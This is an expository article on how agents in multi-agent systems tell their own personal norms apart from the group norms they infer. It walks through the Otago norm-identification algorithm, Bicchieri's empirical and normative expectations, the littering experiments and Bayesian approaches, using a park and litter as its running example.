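# Personal norms and inferred group norms in multi-agent societies

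## Norms an agent holds and norms it infers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) defines norms as informal rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden in a given situation. An agent, which may be a person or a program that chooses its own actions, can hold a norm itself or infer which norms a group has. Suppose one visitor to a public park thinks littering is wrong, and thought so before she arrived. Another has eaten lunch there for a month without seeing anyone object to a dropped wrapper, and has concluded that the park has no rule against it. His conclusion is a belief about other people, and it could be false if, for example, the people who object only come at weekends. Watching the other visitors could not refute her conviction, because it is not a belief about them.

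Most research on norms in multi-agent systems, which are collections of programs that act on their own and interact, had assumed that an agent already knew its society's norms because a leader or an institution had supplied them. *Norm Identification in Multi-agent Societies* (Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues, 2010) examines norm identification, which is how a newcomer could work out the norms without being told. In its design, each agent stores two kinds of norms separately. *Personal norms* (p-norms) are rules that the agent has from its past experience or its preferences. *Group norms* (g-norms) are rules that the agent infers to be in force in the society from its own interactions and from those it observes between others. A footnote describes a p-norm as the agent's personal value. For example, an agent may think that a society should prohibit littering, but the other agents in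 that society may not share this view.

Each agent has both personal norms and group norms. A group norm in this sense is the agent's opinion of what the society's norm is, so we need to distinguish the norms the agent holds, the norms it infers, and what the other agents actually expect.

Savarimuthu and colleagues also set their illustration in a park. Their simulated visitors move about, eat, and sometimes litter. No group norm exists at the start, but a few agents have a p-norm against littering and yell at litterers or shake their heads. Other agents see this only if they are close by, for instance within three cells on a grid. A witness knows that somebody has been scolded but may not know why, and has to search the preceding events for the likely cause. The group norm therefore starts as the personal norm of a minority, and others can detect it because that minority scolds litterers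 openly. The definition doesn't specify how many agents must object before the norm belongs to the group, and a few vocal ones might be enough to convince an observer.

Psychologists had used the term "personal norm" long before this, with a stronger meaning. Schwartz (1977), in *Normative influences on altruism*, explained helping behaviour by feelings of moral obligation to act on personally held norms. In this account, the obligation has to be activated, which depends partly on how serious the need is and whether the responsibility falls on this person in particular. The studies behind the model had found associations between personal norms and behaviour but did not prove cause. Schwartz argued that the associations were partly causal, because they appeared mainly in people whose personality favoured activation and were absent where personality worked against it. A p-norm in the software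 sense is weaker, since it is an entry that the agent checks before it acts, without any feeling of obligation. But the point about activation also applies to the park. A visitor can sincerely hold a norm against littering and still drop a ticket stub on a path where hers would be one of hundreds.

Batzke and Ernst, in *Distinguishing fast change in social norms and slow change in personal norms*, point out that the term "personal norm" is also ambiguous. Some researchers measure what people consider right for themselves, others measure what people consider right for others, and some mix the two. "I should not litter" and "nobody should litter" are different rules. The footnote about prohibiting littering in a society clearly states the second rule, and only that kind of rule gives an agent a reason to shout at a stranger for littering.

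### Norms, values, conventions and sanctions

Calling a personal norm a "personal value" is slightly imprecise. The encyclopedia entry *Social Values and Norms* defines a value as a belief about how desirable a way of acting or an end is. Values tend to be general, and people use them to assess particular acts in particular situations. Care for shared places would be a value, and norms that could follow from it include "do not drop wrappers in the park" and "do not carve your name on the benches".

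Mellema, Jensen and Dignum (2020), in *Social rules for agent systems*, connect the two through what they call moral norms, which rest on a person's own values and may be held even if nobody the person knows agrees. For example, a society may regard wearing a bicycle helmet as responsible, while Dutch people living there keep a personal norm that helmets are needlessly cautious. Such moral norms are personal norms as the term is used here, but not all personal norms are moral norms, since an agent can also acquire one from past experience alone, with no identifiable value behind it.

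A convention is different. The philosopher David Lewis, whose definition Mellema and colleagues use, called a pattern of behaviour a convention if it is common knowledge in a population that everyone conforms to it, expects everyone else to conform, and prefers to conform on condition that the others do. Keeping to the right on a footpath is an example. A visitor who walks on the left bumps into people, which is usually enough of a penalty, whereas the harm from a visitor's littering falls on everybody else.

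*Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (Bicchieri, 2014) uses the prisoner's dilemma to show what a norm adds. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Without a norm, a player's best outcome is to defect while the other cooperates, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating alone. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get their third-best outcome. With a norm of cooperation, sanctions move defecting alone from first place to third. Mutual cooperation becomes the best outcome and mutual defection the second best, while cooperating alone remains the worst. A player now does better by cooperating if the other cooperates, but still does better by defecting if the other defects.

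The new game has two stable states, one in which everybody follows the norm and one in which nobody does, so a park can stay clean or stay filthy. An agent that only wants to do well for itself needs to infer which state it is in, because its best move depends on that.

Sanctions are reactions that penalise the offender or show disapproval. Savarimuthu and colleagues count fines and physical punishment, but also yelling, refusing to deal with the offender and lowering the offender's reputation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives several reasons to distinguish norms from sanctions, which some early theories came close to equating. Some social norms involve no sanctions. Punishing usually burdens the punisher, so people may let an offence pass even when they mind it. And people often keep complying when they are completely anonymous and have almost no chance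 of being caught. A common explanation for this is internalisation, in which a norm learned from others becomes a personal norm that the agent follows even without sanctions. An agent trying to identify norms can therefore treat a scolding as decent evidence of a norm, but the absence of scolding as only weak evidence that there is none.

### What others do and what others approve

So far "the group's norm" has meant two different things. In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) distinguished the descriptive norm, which is what most others do, from the injunctive norm, which is what most others approve or disapprove of. A visitor can learn the descriptive norm for litter by looking at the ground, and the injunctive norm by watching people's faces when somebody drops a wrapper. They also argued that people follow the two norms for different reasons. What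 most people do suggests what is sensible, while going against what most people approve of may bring social sanctions.

Researchers tested the distinction on littering in a hospital parking garage, where 139 people returned to their cars to find a handbill under the windscreen wiper and no bin nearby. The researchers had either covered the floor with rubbish beforehand or cleaned it. On the dirty floor, 41% of people dropped the handbill, compared with 11% on the clean one. In some trials, an accomplice first dropped a handbill in plain view, which drew attention to the floor. The rates in those trials were 54% on the dirty floor and 6% on the clean one, compared with 32% and 14% without the accomplice's littering. American society disapproved of littering equally in every condition, but people littered more when the state of the floor suggested that others did too.

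The most surprising and least certain result is that seeing somebody litter on a clean floor appeared to make people litter less (6% instead of 14%), supposedly because the single offence reminded them how clean everything else was. That difference was not statistically significant on its own. A second experiment gave handbills to 358 visitors in an amusement park and sent them down a path littered with between none and sixteen handbills. Littering fell from 18% on the bare path to 10% with one handbill on the ground, then rose to about 40% in the dirtiest settings. The initial dip was again not significant. FORRT's *Social Norms*, an online teaching chapter, describes a 2021 replication by Bergquist and colleagues in which the state of the surroundings did influence littering, but even one piece of litter could lead people to break the rule. The evidence that dirty settings increase littering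 looks solid overall, but the dip probably deserves little weight.

Others' approval has its own effect on behavior, seemingly a steadier one than what others do. In the follow-up experiments of *The Transsituational Influence of Social Norms*, drawing people's attention to the injunctive norm reduced littering in both clean and dirty places, while the descriptive norm's influence was much less general.

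Descriptive and injunctive norms are facts about a group, and an agent has only beliefs about them. Bicchieri names two such beliefs. An *empirical expectation* is the first-order belief that a sufficiently large part of the relevant group conforms to the norm. A *normative expectation* is the second-order belief that a sufficiently large part of the group thinks one ought to conform, and may sanction those who do not. Researchers often use the two sets of terms interchangeably. *Modelling social norms*, for example, lists descriptive norms beside empirical expectations and injunctive norms beside normative expectations. But it also notes that people can misperceive what others believe, so it seems worth keeping the beliefs separate from the facts when an agent infers norms.

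On Bicchieri's account, a social norm exists where people prefer to conform on condition that they hold both empirical and normative expectations. A convention needs only the empirical one, since believing that everybody keeps right is reason enough to keep right too. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* explains that where a rule goes against narrow self-interest, the belief that others comply can even be an incentive to free-ride, so normative expectations have to supply the missing motivation. For example, someone who believes that everyone else uses the bin may see little harm in dropping one wrapper.

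An inferred group norm can therefore rest on either kind of evidence, and the two kinds can disagree. A path may be covered in wrappers even though people scowl at anyone who drops one. A path may also be spotless only because a crew cleans it at night. The software agents described above infer their group norms from sanctions, so a g-norm is closer to a normative expectation than to an empirical one. An agent that counted wrappers instead would learn something different and might well reach the opposite conclusion about the same park.

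### Where the two kinds of norm meet

Leaving that split aside for a moment, an agent may hold or lack a norm against littering, and so may the group around it.

| Does the agent hold the norm? | Does the group have it? | In the park |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A visitor takes her wrapper to the bin, as she would if she were alone, and other visitors scold anyone who does not. |
| Yes | No | A visitor pockets her wrapper while people around her drop theirs, and they cannot see why she is glaring. |
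| No | Yes | A visitor sees nothing wrong with dropping a wrapper but uses the bin, having watched a stranger shout at a litterer. |
| No | No | Visitors drop wrappers where they stand, and nobody looks up. |

An agent can look up its own norms, but it can only estimate the group's. If it has never seen anyone object to an action, it may infer that the group has no norm against it, and learn otherwise only when it takes the action and others object.

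Of the two mixed rows, the one where the visitor does not mind litter but the group does is harder on the visitor. She must either walk to the bin or risk a scolding, whereas a tidy visitor can still be tidy where the group permits littering, at least if she doesn't correct other people. Conflicts are worse when a group *requires* what an agent's own norm forbids. Bicchieri mentions communities that expect families to marry off their daughters as soon as they reach puberty. A parent there who thinks this is wrong cannot satisfy both norms by keeping quiet.

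Agents in the same society can fall in different rows because they started with different preferences. Savarimuthu and colleagues expect p-norms to vary in any society whose members have different backgrounds. The agents may also have observed different things. With a view of three cells, an agent by the fountain and an agent by the gate see different parts of the park. Even agents with identical observations may fall in different rows, since Bicchieri remarks that people differ in how many followers they think a norm needs to count as one.

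Gains and losses mostly affect what an agent does about a norm once it has one. A selfish agent may ignore the norm when no enforcer is around, an altruistic one may punish an offender at a loss to itself, and an opportunist complies unless it benefits from not doing so. Personal norms and inferred group norms can also differ because they change at different speeds, at least in people. In Batzke and Ernst's experiment, participants' beliefs about social norms shifted quickly when their co-players' behaviour changed, but their personal norms shifted more slowly. Someone who has just changed groups is likely to keep the old group's rules for a while after recognising the new ones.

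What should an agent do, then, when its personal norm and the group norm it has inferred point in different directions? Bicchieri predicts that people will go with their normative expectations and not with their personal normative beliefs. That is a forecast of behaviour, and it leaves open what would be sensible, or what a designer should build. The main answers on offer are these:

- The agent should keep the two kinds of norm in separate lists, check its actions against both, and decide case by case.
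- It should give each kind a weight, alongside its material interests, and act on the balance.
- It should take the group's norm as its own, so that it complies even when nobody is watching.
- It should judge the group's norm by its own values and adopt it only if it passes.
- It should learn what the group in fact enforces and follow that, whatever it would have preferred.

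## Keeping two lists of norms

In the architecture that Savarimuthu and colleagues designed at the University of Otago in New Zealand, an agent updates only one of its two stores of norms from evidence. Nothing it sees in its current society changes its personal norms, while its group norms are always open to revision. An agent goes through six steps:

1. It watches what happens around it.
2. It records each event in memory, for example that agent A ate, or that agent B yelled at agent A.
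3. If the event signals approval or disapproval, as a yell does, it also copies the event into a store of special events.
4. After a special event, it checks whether it already has a relevant norm, personal or group. If not, it can search its memory for whatever provoked the yell. Any norm that it finds this way goes into the store of group norms.
5. When it sees another agent break a norm from either store, it decides whether to sanction the offender or let the matter pass.
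6. Before it acts, it can check the action against both stores and decide whether to go ahead.

Most of the design work went into step 4. Savarimuthu and colleagues assume that an agent can already tell a sanction from an ordinary event, and admit that making this distinction is itself difficult.

### How a scolding becomes a candidate norm

The search in step 4 uses the Candidate Norm Inference algorithm, which starts from a sanction and works backwards. Suppose agent A eats, drops a wrapper and walks on, and agent B then yells at A. Agent C sees this but does not know what B objected to. C therefore stores the last few events before the yell, say three, as an *event episode*. With e for eating, l for littering and m for moving, this episode is e-l-m.

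One episode is not enough to find a pattern. The paper works through an example in which an observer has seen ten sanctions, with these events before them:

e-l-m, l-e-l, m-e-l, e-l-e, e-l-e, l-e-l, e-e-l, m-e-l, e-l-m, e-l-e

The observer first prunes events that are too common to be informative. For each event E, it calculates an occurrence probability over everything in its memory, whether or not a sanction followed:

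$$OP(E) = \frac{\text{number of occurrences of } E}{\text{total number of events}}$$

If this reaches a pruning threshold, here 50%, the observer deletes the event from all its episodes. Visitors to a park spend much of their time walking about, so the example assumes that moving is above 50% and drops out. That leaves:

e-l, l-e-l, e-l, e-l-e, e-l-e, l-e-l, e-e-l, e-l, e-l, e-l-e

The observer prunes very common events because people rarely yell at others for something everybody does all the time. This seems fine for walking, but it could hide a norm that most people break. If littering made up more than half of all events, the observer would delete it before looking for what caused the yelling. A later journal version of the work, *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies*, leaves out the pruning step.

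Next, the observer counts how many of the ten episodes contain each pattern. It starts with single events and builds longer patterns only from those that reach an inference threshold. The events in a pattern have to be adjacent, so l-e-l contains le and el but not ll.

| Pattern | Share of episodes | Survives a 50% threshold? | Survives a 100% threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| e | 100% | Yes | Yes |
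| l | 100% | Yes | Yes |
| el | 100% | Yes | Yes |
| le | 50% | Yes | No |
| ee | 10% | No | No |
| ll | 0% | No | No |

At the 50% threshold, the observer then tests ele and lel and rejects both, because they appear in only 30% and 20% of the episodes. This leaves e, l, el and le as candidate norms. At the 100% threshold, the candidates are just e, l and el. The algorithm includes patterns with repeated events because a society may punish someone for dropping two wrappers but not for dropping one. To generate these patterns, Savarimuthu and colleagues had to modify WINEPI, an existing method for mining frequent sequences of events.

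So the candidates include "do not litter", but also "do not eat" with an equally good score. Agents in this example eat around the time they litter, so eating precedes every scolding too. The algorithm calculates how often eating came before a sanction, whereas the observer really needs to know how often a sanction came after eating. For that it would have to count the lunches that nobody objected to, and the algorithm ignores episodes without a sanction. (Bayesian inference, which compares the odds of a norm with the odds of there being none, can make use of such evidence.)

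The observer takes its highest-scoring candidate to a nearby agent and asks whether it is a norm of the society. If the agent says yes, the candidate becomes a group norm; if not, it goes to the bottom of the list and the observer asks about the next one. The observer continues through the list even after a success, because a society can have several norms at once.

*Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* gives two reasons why a newcomer doesn't simply ask what the norms are when it arrives. The full list could be long and mostly irrelevant to what the newcomer is doing. Other agents might also lie, and a newcomer with its own candidate norms is harder to mislead than one that knows nothing, although another agent can still lie about a particular candidate. The paper suggests that an agent could instead test a candidate by breaking it, for instance by dropping a wrapper to see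 whether anybody yells.

### What happened in the simulated park

Savarimuthu and colleagues ran the algorithm in a park with 100 agents. Fifty did not litter, 46 did, and four were non-litterers who sometimes punished litterers. For one agent, an inference threshold of 25% produced seven candidate norms, 50% produced three (e, el and l), and 100% produced only "do not eat", which nobody in this park enforced.

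Littering appeared in only half of this agent's episodes, even though the punishers objected to nothing else. Perhaps some punishers reacted so late that the littering was no longer among the last few events. In the equivalent run in the journal version, littering preceded every sanction, and the same thresholds gave seven, five and three candidates. In the first run, however, a strict threshold discarded the true norm and kept the false one.

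This matters because the agents can adjust their own thresholds. They start at 50%. When the norms stay the same, they raise the threshold by five points, which saves computation, and when they find no norm, they lower it by five. In a stable park with one norm, the threshold climbs to 100%. An agent with the first run's experience would then have only the false candidate to ask about. Littering would return to its list only after it lowered the threshold.

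How quickly agents identify a norm depends heavily on whom they can ask to verify it. In a sample run in *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies*, all agents had identified a norm by iteration 91 if they could ask only the punishers, and by iteration 7 if they could ask any agent that already had the norm. Punishers made up 4% of the population, so agents that needed to find one could wait a long time.

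The norms that agents inferred changed when the punishers changed. In one run of the original study, punishers could enter and leave, and some of them objected to eating. All agents had inferred a norm against eating by about iteration 225 and a norm against littering by about iteration 585, and the society had both norms from then on. An agent that moved between societies also inferred different norms in different places. In the journal version, such an agent entered a society where some punishers objected to littering and others to eating, and it identified the norm against littering first. The punishers of littering reacted to 25% of offences, and the punishers of eating to only 5%.

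When travelling agents recorded the norms of each society they left, about 80% of a society's members had identified its norm on average, compared with 50% without such records. The journal version reports 77% and 47%. A returning agent with a record can immediately ask whether the old norm still holds, while an agent without one has to wait until it sees somebody yell. The records help less if the punishers move around, because the old norm may no longer apply.

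In two further experiments, each agent had a satisfaction score between 0 and 100, starting at 50. A litterer gained a point by littering and lost one when a punisher caught it. A non-litterer lost a point when it saw littering and gained one when it saw none. Every act of littering also lowered every agent's score by 1/N of a point, where N is the number of agents. The agents tried two societies, only one of which had punishers, and then chose the one where they scored higher.

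The agents sorted themselves by type. The litterers had left the society with punishers by iteration 160, and all the non-litterers had moved into it by iteration 350. In a longer run, the punishers switched societies at iteration 500, after which the litterers left again and the non-litterers followed the punishers. The agents in these runs did not infer norms. When agents did infer them, the separation finished about 100 iterations sooner, because a litterer that had identified the norm could stop littering and leave before repeated punishment lowered its score.

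The conflict between litterers and punishers ended in these runs without any agent giving up a preference. It ended because the litterers had somewhere else to go and lost nothing by moving, which is an optimistic assumption for most societies.

### Where the group norm comes from and when it ends

In the 100-agent park, the personal norm of four punishers becomes the group norm. Until other agents have learned the norm, only these four can confirm it to an agent that asks. The algorithm would give the same result if all the other agents were indifferent to litter, and the same process could sustain a norm that most members privately reject.

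*Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* describes personal norms as potential social norms, which become social if other agents observe them and breaking them attracts sanctions. It also allows for the possibility that a punisher is enforcing a group norm from a society it used to belong to. A newcomer could then mistake that norm for a local one.

In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) reviewed 15 years of methods for identifying norms and asked whether each could distinguish a personal norm from a group norm. Alcaraz counts the Otago algorithms among those that can, partly because an agent can check a candidate norm with its peers. But if those peers all learned the norm from the same four punishers, their agreement adds very little evidence that it is a group norm. Alcaraz says that how an agent could make the distinction alone remains an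 open problem, and warns that methods that can't make it may be unsuitable for modelling people, who may have many personal norms.

Agents in the park simulations lose nothing by punishing others, which probably makes a small minority look more powerful than it would otherwise be. An earlier paper, *Social norm emergence in virtual agent societies* (Savarimuthu, Purvis and Purvis, 2008), included a penalty for punishers. It simulated 100 agents, half of whom littered at the start. Each agent began with a score of 100, gained 0.5 by littering or lost 0.5 by not littering, and lost 1/N for every agent that littered. The more stubborn a litterer was, the more punishments it took to make it stop. Any agent whose score fell below 50 switched to the opposite behaviour.

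When each punishment lowered the punisher's score by 0.01, littering died out if the share of punishers was 25% or 50%. With 10%, the society moved towards cleanliness for a while, but then the punishers' scores fell to the minimum, they took up littering to survive, and everyone ended up littering. With 25% punishers, the norm against littering still won when each punishment took 0.1 off the punisher's score, won in some runs and lost in others at 0.5, and lost at 1 and at 10. This fits the political scientist Robert Axelrod's view that social norms are best at preventing small offences where punishers lose little by enforcing them.

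Information about litter could make up for a shortage of punishers. In another version, agents could consult a shared source, such as a newspaper, about how littered the park was. Once the litter count passed 50, non-litterers who had not been punishing others could start doing so. At a cost of 0.1 with 10% punishers, this produced a clean society instead of a littering one. The 2008 model examines whether agents comply with the norm, while the later park runs mostly examine whether they can identify it, so their numbers are not directly comparable. Still, four punishers in a hundred might not last long if each scolding had a cost to them.

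Each agent re-evaluates its group norms at intervals and deletes any for which it finds no evidence of sanctions, so group norms disappear after the sanctions stop. In one run in *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies*, a society lost the agent that punished eating around iteration 440 and the agent that punished littering around iteration 463. Both norms had disappeared by iteration 560. Some agents had deleted the norms after finding no sanctions. Others had moved away, and their replacements arrived with no norms and saw no sanctions.

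An agent may see no punishment because the punishers have left, or because everyone has accepted the norm so thoroughly that there is nobody to punish. In the second case, an agent that deletes the norm makes a mistake, and may discover this only when it litters, somebody yells, and it has to infer the norm again. Agents could therefore forget a group norm because it works so well. The deletion rule doesn't apply to personal norms, so a visitor who thought littering was wrong before the punishers left still thinks so afterwards.

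### Obligations

The algorithm described so far finds only prohibitions. Obligations are harder to infer because the sanction follows something that did not happen. If a waiter yells at a customer who ate, paid and left, the cause may be the missing tip, which the observer will not find among the customer's recorded actions. Savarimuthu (2011), in *Mechanisms for norm emergence and norm identification in multi-agent societies*, presents one architecture that can identify both prohibitions and obligations, and shows that an agent can also identify conditional norms.

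To find an obligation, the agent also needs the episodes without sanctions, which the prohibition algorithm discards. It looks for a sequence that the sanctioned customers have in common, such as pay-depart, then searches the unsanctioned episodes for sequences that contain the same events and at least one more, such as pay-tip-depart. Tipping becomes a candidate obligation, which the agent verifies by asking, as before.

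An agent that looks for both obligations and prohibitions should identify the obligations first, as *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* recommends. Otherwise, an agent in a restaurant might notice that eating and paying preceded every yell and conclude that both are prohibited there.

### What the two lists leave undecided

Savarimuthu and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They did not test a rogue agent that punishes random actions, although they expect verification to deal with it, because punishers can explain their reasons to anyone who asks. That seems optimistic if the rogue also lies. Their agents can identify norms that coexist, such as those against eating and littering, but the paper does not explain how an agent would recognise or handle norms that conflict. Sanctions also have to be visible and follow soon after the offence. An observer would get no useful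 episode from a speeding fine that arrives two days later, or from a quiet loss of reputation.

Other researchers have raised further problems. *Mining International Political Norms from the GDELT Database* (2020) observes that most work on norm learning, including the Otago work, has inferred norms only from simulated societies. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020) notes that such methods depend on a violation signal, and proposes that a newcomer instead infer other agents' goals from their actions and use their plans to identify prohibited or obligatory situations. This could work in a park where nobody ever yells, but it might also infer a norm where none exists, for example when visitors avoid a path only because it is muddy.

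The most important gap is in steps 5 and 6, where the agent consults both lists. Suppose its personal norm requires it to speak up when somebody litters, while the group norm prohibits shouting at strangers. If it sees a stranger drop a wrapper and intends to shout, the two norms conflict, and the architecture has no rule for what it should do next. Savarimuthu and colleagues say the decision may depend on the agent's utility, including its personality and goals, and leave the details for future work.

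Separate lists are still useful without such a rule. An agent that merged them would lose track of which norms were its own, so it could not drop a society's norms on leaving while keeping the ones it arrived with. It also could not tell when a conflict was between its own norms and the group's. Separate lists let the agent detect such a conflict, but the designer has to add a way to resolve it.

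*Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies* (Ren, Cui and colleagues, 2024) presents CRSEC, an architecture for agents whose actions are chosen by a large language model. Each agent has a single database of personal norms, including those it has picked up from others. Each entry contains the norm in plain language, its type, an importance score from 1 to 100, and two markers, one for whether the norm is active and one for whether it is valid.

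A norm that an agent picks up from a conversation or an observation starts out inactive. It becomes active only if it matches what the agent heard or saw, doesn't duplicate a norm in the database, has the right type, and doesn't conflict with a norm that is already active. A conflicting norm stays in the database but remains inactive. This check ignores the importance scores, so the earlier norm stays active even if the later one has a higher score. Two agents that hear the same pair of conflicting rules in opposite orders could therefore follow different rules.

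The check compares new norms only with existing norms, not with the agent's habits or tastes. In one case Ren and colleagues describe, other agents gradually persuaded a seasoned smoker to accept "no smoking indoors" as a personal norm, and he later reminded another agent who had broken it.

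## Why different experience leads to different conclusions

An agent in the Otago park either has a norm on its list or doesn't. It could instead treat "this park has a norm against littering" as a hypothesis, hold it with some probability, and revise that probability as it watches people. Bayes' rule gives the size of each revision. The *prior* is the probability the agent gives the norm before it looks. The *likelihood* is how probable the observed events would be if the norm existed, and the agent needs another likelihood for the case where it doesn't. The *posterior* is the probability it ends up with, which then becomes the prior for whatever it sees next. With N for the norm and D for the observations:

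$$\frac{P(N \mid D)}{P(\text{no } N \mid D)} = \frac{P(N)}{P(\text{no } N)} \times \frac{P(D \mid N)}{P(D \mid \text{no } N)}$$

The agent multiplies its prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is above 1 if the observations favour the norm and below 1 if they count against it.

### Priors and samples

Suppose bystanders scold litterers 30% of the time if the park has a norm against littering, and 2% of the time if it doesn't, perhaps out of bad temper. An agent watches five people litter and sees a bystander scold exactly one of them. The probability of this is 5 × 0.3 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.360 with the norm and 5 × 0.02 × 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.092 without it, so the likelihood ratio in favor of the norm is about 3.9.

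| What the agent has seen | Belief if the prior was 0.5 | Belief if the prior was 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Five acts of littering, no scolding | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Five acts, one scolding | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| Twenty acts, four scoldings | 0.996 | 0.92 |

After five acts with one scolding, the sceptical agent still thinks the norm is unlikely. After twenty acts with four scoldings, its belief is close to that of less sceptical agents. The effect of different priors therefore fades as agents see the same evidence, unless an agent gives the norm a prior probability of exactly zero, in which case no evidence can change its belief.

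Disagreements caused by different samples are harder to resolve. Two agents with the same prior of 0.5 can end up at 0.80 and 0.16 because one happened to see a scolding and the other didn't. Neither has made a mistake. Even in a park that has the norm, about 17% of agents that watch five acts will see no scolding (0.7⁵). The two agents' estimates will converge if both keep watching random litterers, but not if one always eats lunch by the fountain and the other by the gate, where nobody scolds anyone.

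The two agents could also pool their observations. Together they have seen one scolding in ten acts, which gives a posterior of 0.42, lower than the midpoint of their separate beliefs. *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (2014) includes a proof that if Bayesian agents have private evidence that is independent given the truth, and they come to hold the same belief, it must be the belief they would have reached by sharing all their evidence. So these two agents can't reach agreement by averaging their beliefs.

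In the example, a scolding is also much stronger evidence than an unscolded act. A scolding multiplies the odds of the norm by 15, while an unscolded act only divides them by 1.4, so one scolding offsets about eight unscolded acts. In the long run, an agent with these likelihoods will conclude that the norm exists if it sees more than about one in nine litterers get scolded.

People seem to revise their beliefs about a norm when they see others break or enforce it. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, described two scenes to 200 Americans, one about returning a tray in a restaurant and one about littering. Participants thought the norm was less likely to exist after somebody broke it, and more likely again after an onlooker objected.

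Tan and Ong also compared several models of how people make these judgments. A model in which only norms influence behaviour fitted the answers badly, with correlations of 0.38 for trays and 0.46 for litter. Models that also included each person's desires reached correlations of 0.83 to 0.98, although desires alone did about as well for trays. An observer has to consider both norms and desires because someone who carries a wrapper to the bin may simply like tidiness. Desires differ from person to person while a norm is shared, so an observer can learn the norm by combining observations of many strangers. But Tan and Ong's participants disagreed about how strongly norms affect behaviour, and many were already certain that the norm existed before they saw anyone act.

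### Bayesian norm identification in software

In *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (2016), Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues gave this kind of reasoning to software agents. Their agents travel between 35 points on a graph, and the possible norms concern where they may or must go, such as "never visit this point". An observer uses both sanctions and the routes agents choose to compare each candidate norm with the hypothesis that there are no norms.

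An agent can learn a norm from compliance by watching which routes people take. Suppose four equally good paths lead to the park gate, two of them across the lawn. Without a norm, a visitor takes any given path a quarter of the time. If the park bans walking on the lawn and visitors comply 99% of the time, each path around the lawn gets about half the traffic. Each visitor seen on a path around the lawn therefore roughly doubles the agent's odds that the norm exists, even if nobody yells at anyone for breaking it.

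Cranefield and colleagues assumed much stricter enforcement than in the littering example, with bystanders noticing 99% of violations and sanctioning 99% of those they notice. At these rates, one unpunished violation divides the odds of a norm by about 50. An agent set up for such a strict society would dismiss a real norm in a lax society after seeing one litterer go unpunished.

The method also allows a 1% chance at each step of a punishment unrelated to any norm, including one from a bystander whose personal values the agent has offended. This treats personal norms as random noise, which poorly describes the four punishers in the Otago park, who objected only to littering.

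In a test where agents broke norms 30% of the time, 67% of the Bayesian agent's plans complied with the true norms after 20 observations, compared with 5% for the Otago approach and none for a method based on plan recognition. The latter two tended to rule out routes that the society allowed. The comparison probably favors the Bayesian method, since Cranefield and colleagues wrote the test norms in the form it uses, and they acknowledge a possible mismatch. The Bayesian method also considers norms one at a time, and the researchers left conflicting norms for future work.

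### Norm-augmented Markov games

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, removed sanctions altogether. A Markov game is a model in which several agents act step by step in a shared world, where their actions change the state of the world and each agent collects its own rewards. The norm-augmented version gives each agent beliefs about which norms the others follow. A norm ν is a function that takes an agent's history h and returns 0 if the agent complied and 1 if it violated the norm. The agent then subtracts the expected penalty for violations from its own reward:

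$$R'_i = R_i - \sum_{\nu} P_i(\nu \mid h)\, C_i(\nu)\, \nu(h)$$

Here R is what agent i wants for itself, P is the probability the agent gives the norm, and C is how much the agent minds breaking it. The agent's desires stay separate from the group's norms, and the less sure it is of a norm, the less that norm restrains it. In practice the agents use a shortcut. Some obey every norm with a probability of at least 0.95. Others draw a random set of norms according to their probabilities, obey that set for 10 or 15 steps, and draw again.

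The agents live among apple orchards beside a river. Apples grow back more slowly when agents have picked an orchard nearly bare or let the river get dirty. Each agent's appearance shows whether it is a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian". A prohibition forbids an action under a given condition, such as stepping onto a cell that has apples if it lies in another agent's territory. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For instance, a cleaner that finds the river more than 30% polluted must clean it within 20 steps. Oldenburg and Tan generated 68 candidate rules like these and gave each a prior probability of 0.05.

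The learner assumes that everyone else already knows one shared set of norms for certain and nearly always complies with it. For each rule, it works out what the others would do if they pursued their own rewards while obeying the rule, and compares this with what they do. An agent that walks around a ripe apple on someone else's land gives up a reward, which is hard to explain without a norm, so the learner raises the norm's probability. If the agent takes the apple, the learner lowers that probability. To simplify the calculation, it updates the probability of each rule as though no other norm existed.

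In the first experiment, a newcomer watched three experienced agents follow five norms for 300 steps. By the end, it had accepted 83% of the real norms on average. Methods that learn by trial and error, without a model of the other agents, can need millions of steps. However, only 32% of the rules the newcomer accepted were real norms. For instance, it concluded that nobody may move while the river is more than 55% dirty. The cleaners never let the river get that dirty, so nobody ever broke this rule. The newcomer also accepted near-duplicates of real norms.

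The newcomer made the opposite mistake about farmers, who were supposed to pay their cleaners in apples. Farmers had to chase their cleaners around the map to do this and often failed. The newcomer took these failures as evidence against the obligation, so its belief in it averaged only 0.4.

With the norms, the group collected more reward and kept more of its orchards alive. In another experiment, agents died and "children" with low priors replaced them. The prohibition against picking an orchard too bare survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations died out, and even a lifespan of 600 steps did not reliably preserve them. A young cleaner has just one other cleaner to learn from, whereas everybody demonstrates the prohibition. The agents also resampled their norms every 10 steps, so a cleaner might give up halfway to the river, leaving the others even less cleaning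 to observe.

### When shared evidence doesn't bring agreement

The agents in the table converged because they agreed about what a scolding means. The general result goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage. A Bayesian who gives the truth some probability will eventually learn it from informative signals, so two Bayesians who see the same signals will eventually agree. But both must know how often each signal would occur if the norm existed and if it didn't.

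Suppose the park has the norm but people rarely enforce it, and two observers with priors of 0.5 watch 100 people litter and bystanders scold five of them. One observer expects bystanders to scold 5% of litterers if the norm exists, and ends up 84% sure that it does. The other expects 30%, as in the original example, and ends up putting the odds that the norm exists at about one in a hundred million. Although they have the same prior and the same evidence, their beliefs will diverge further if they keep watching.

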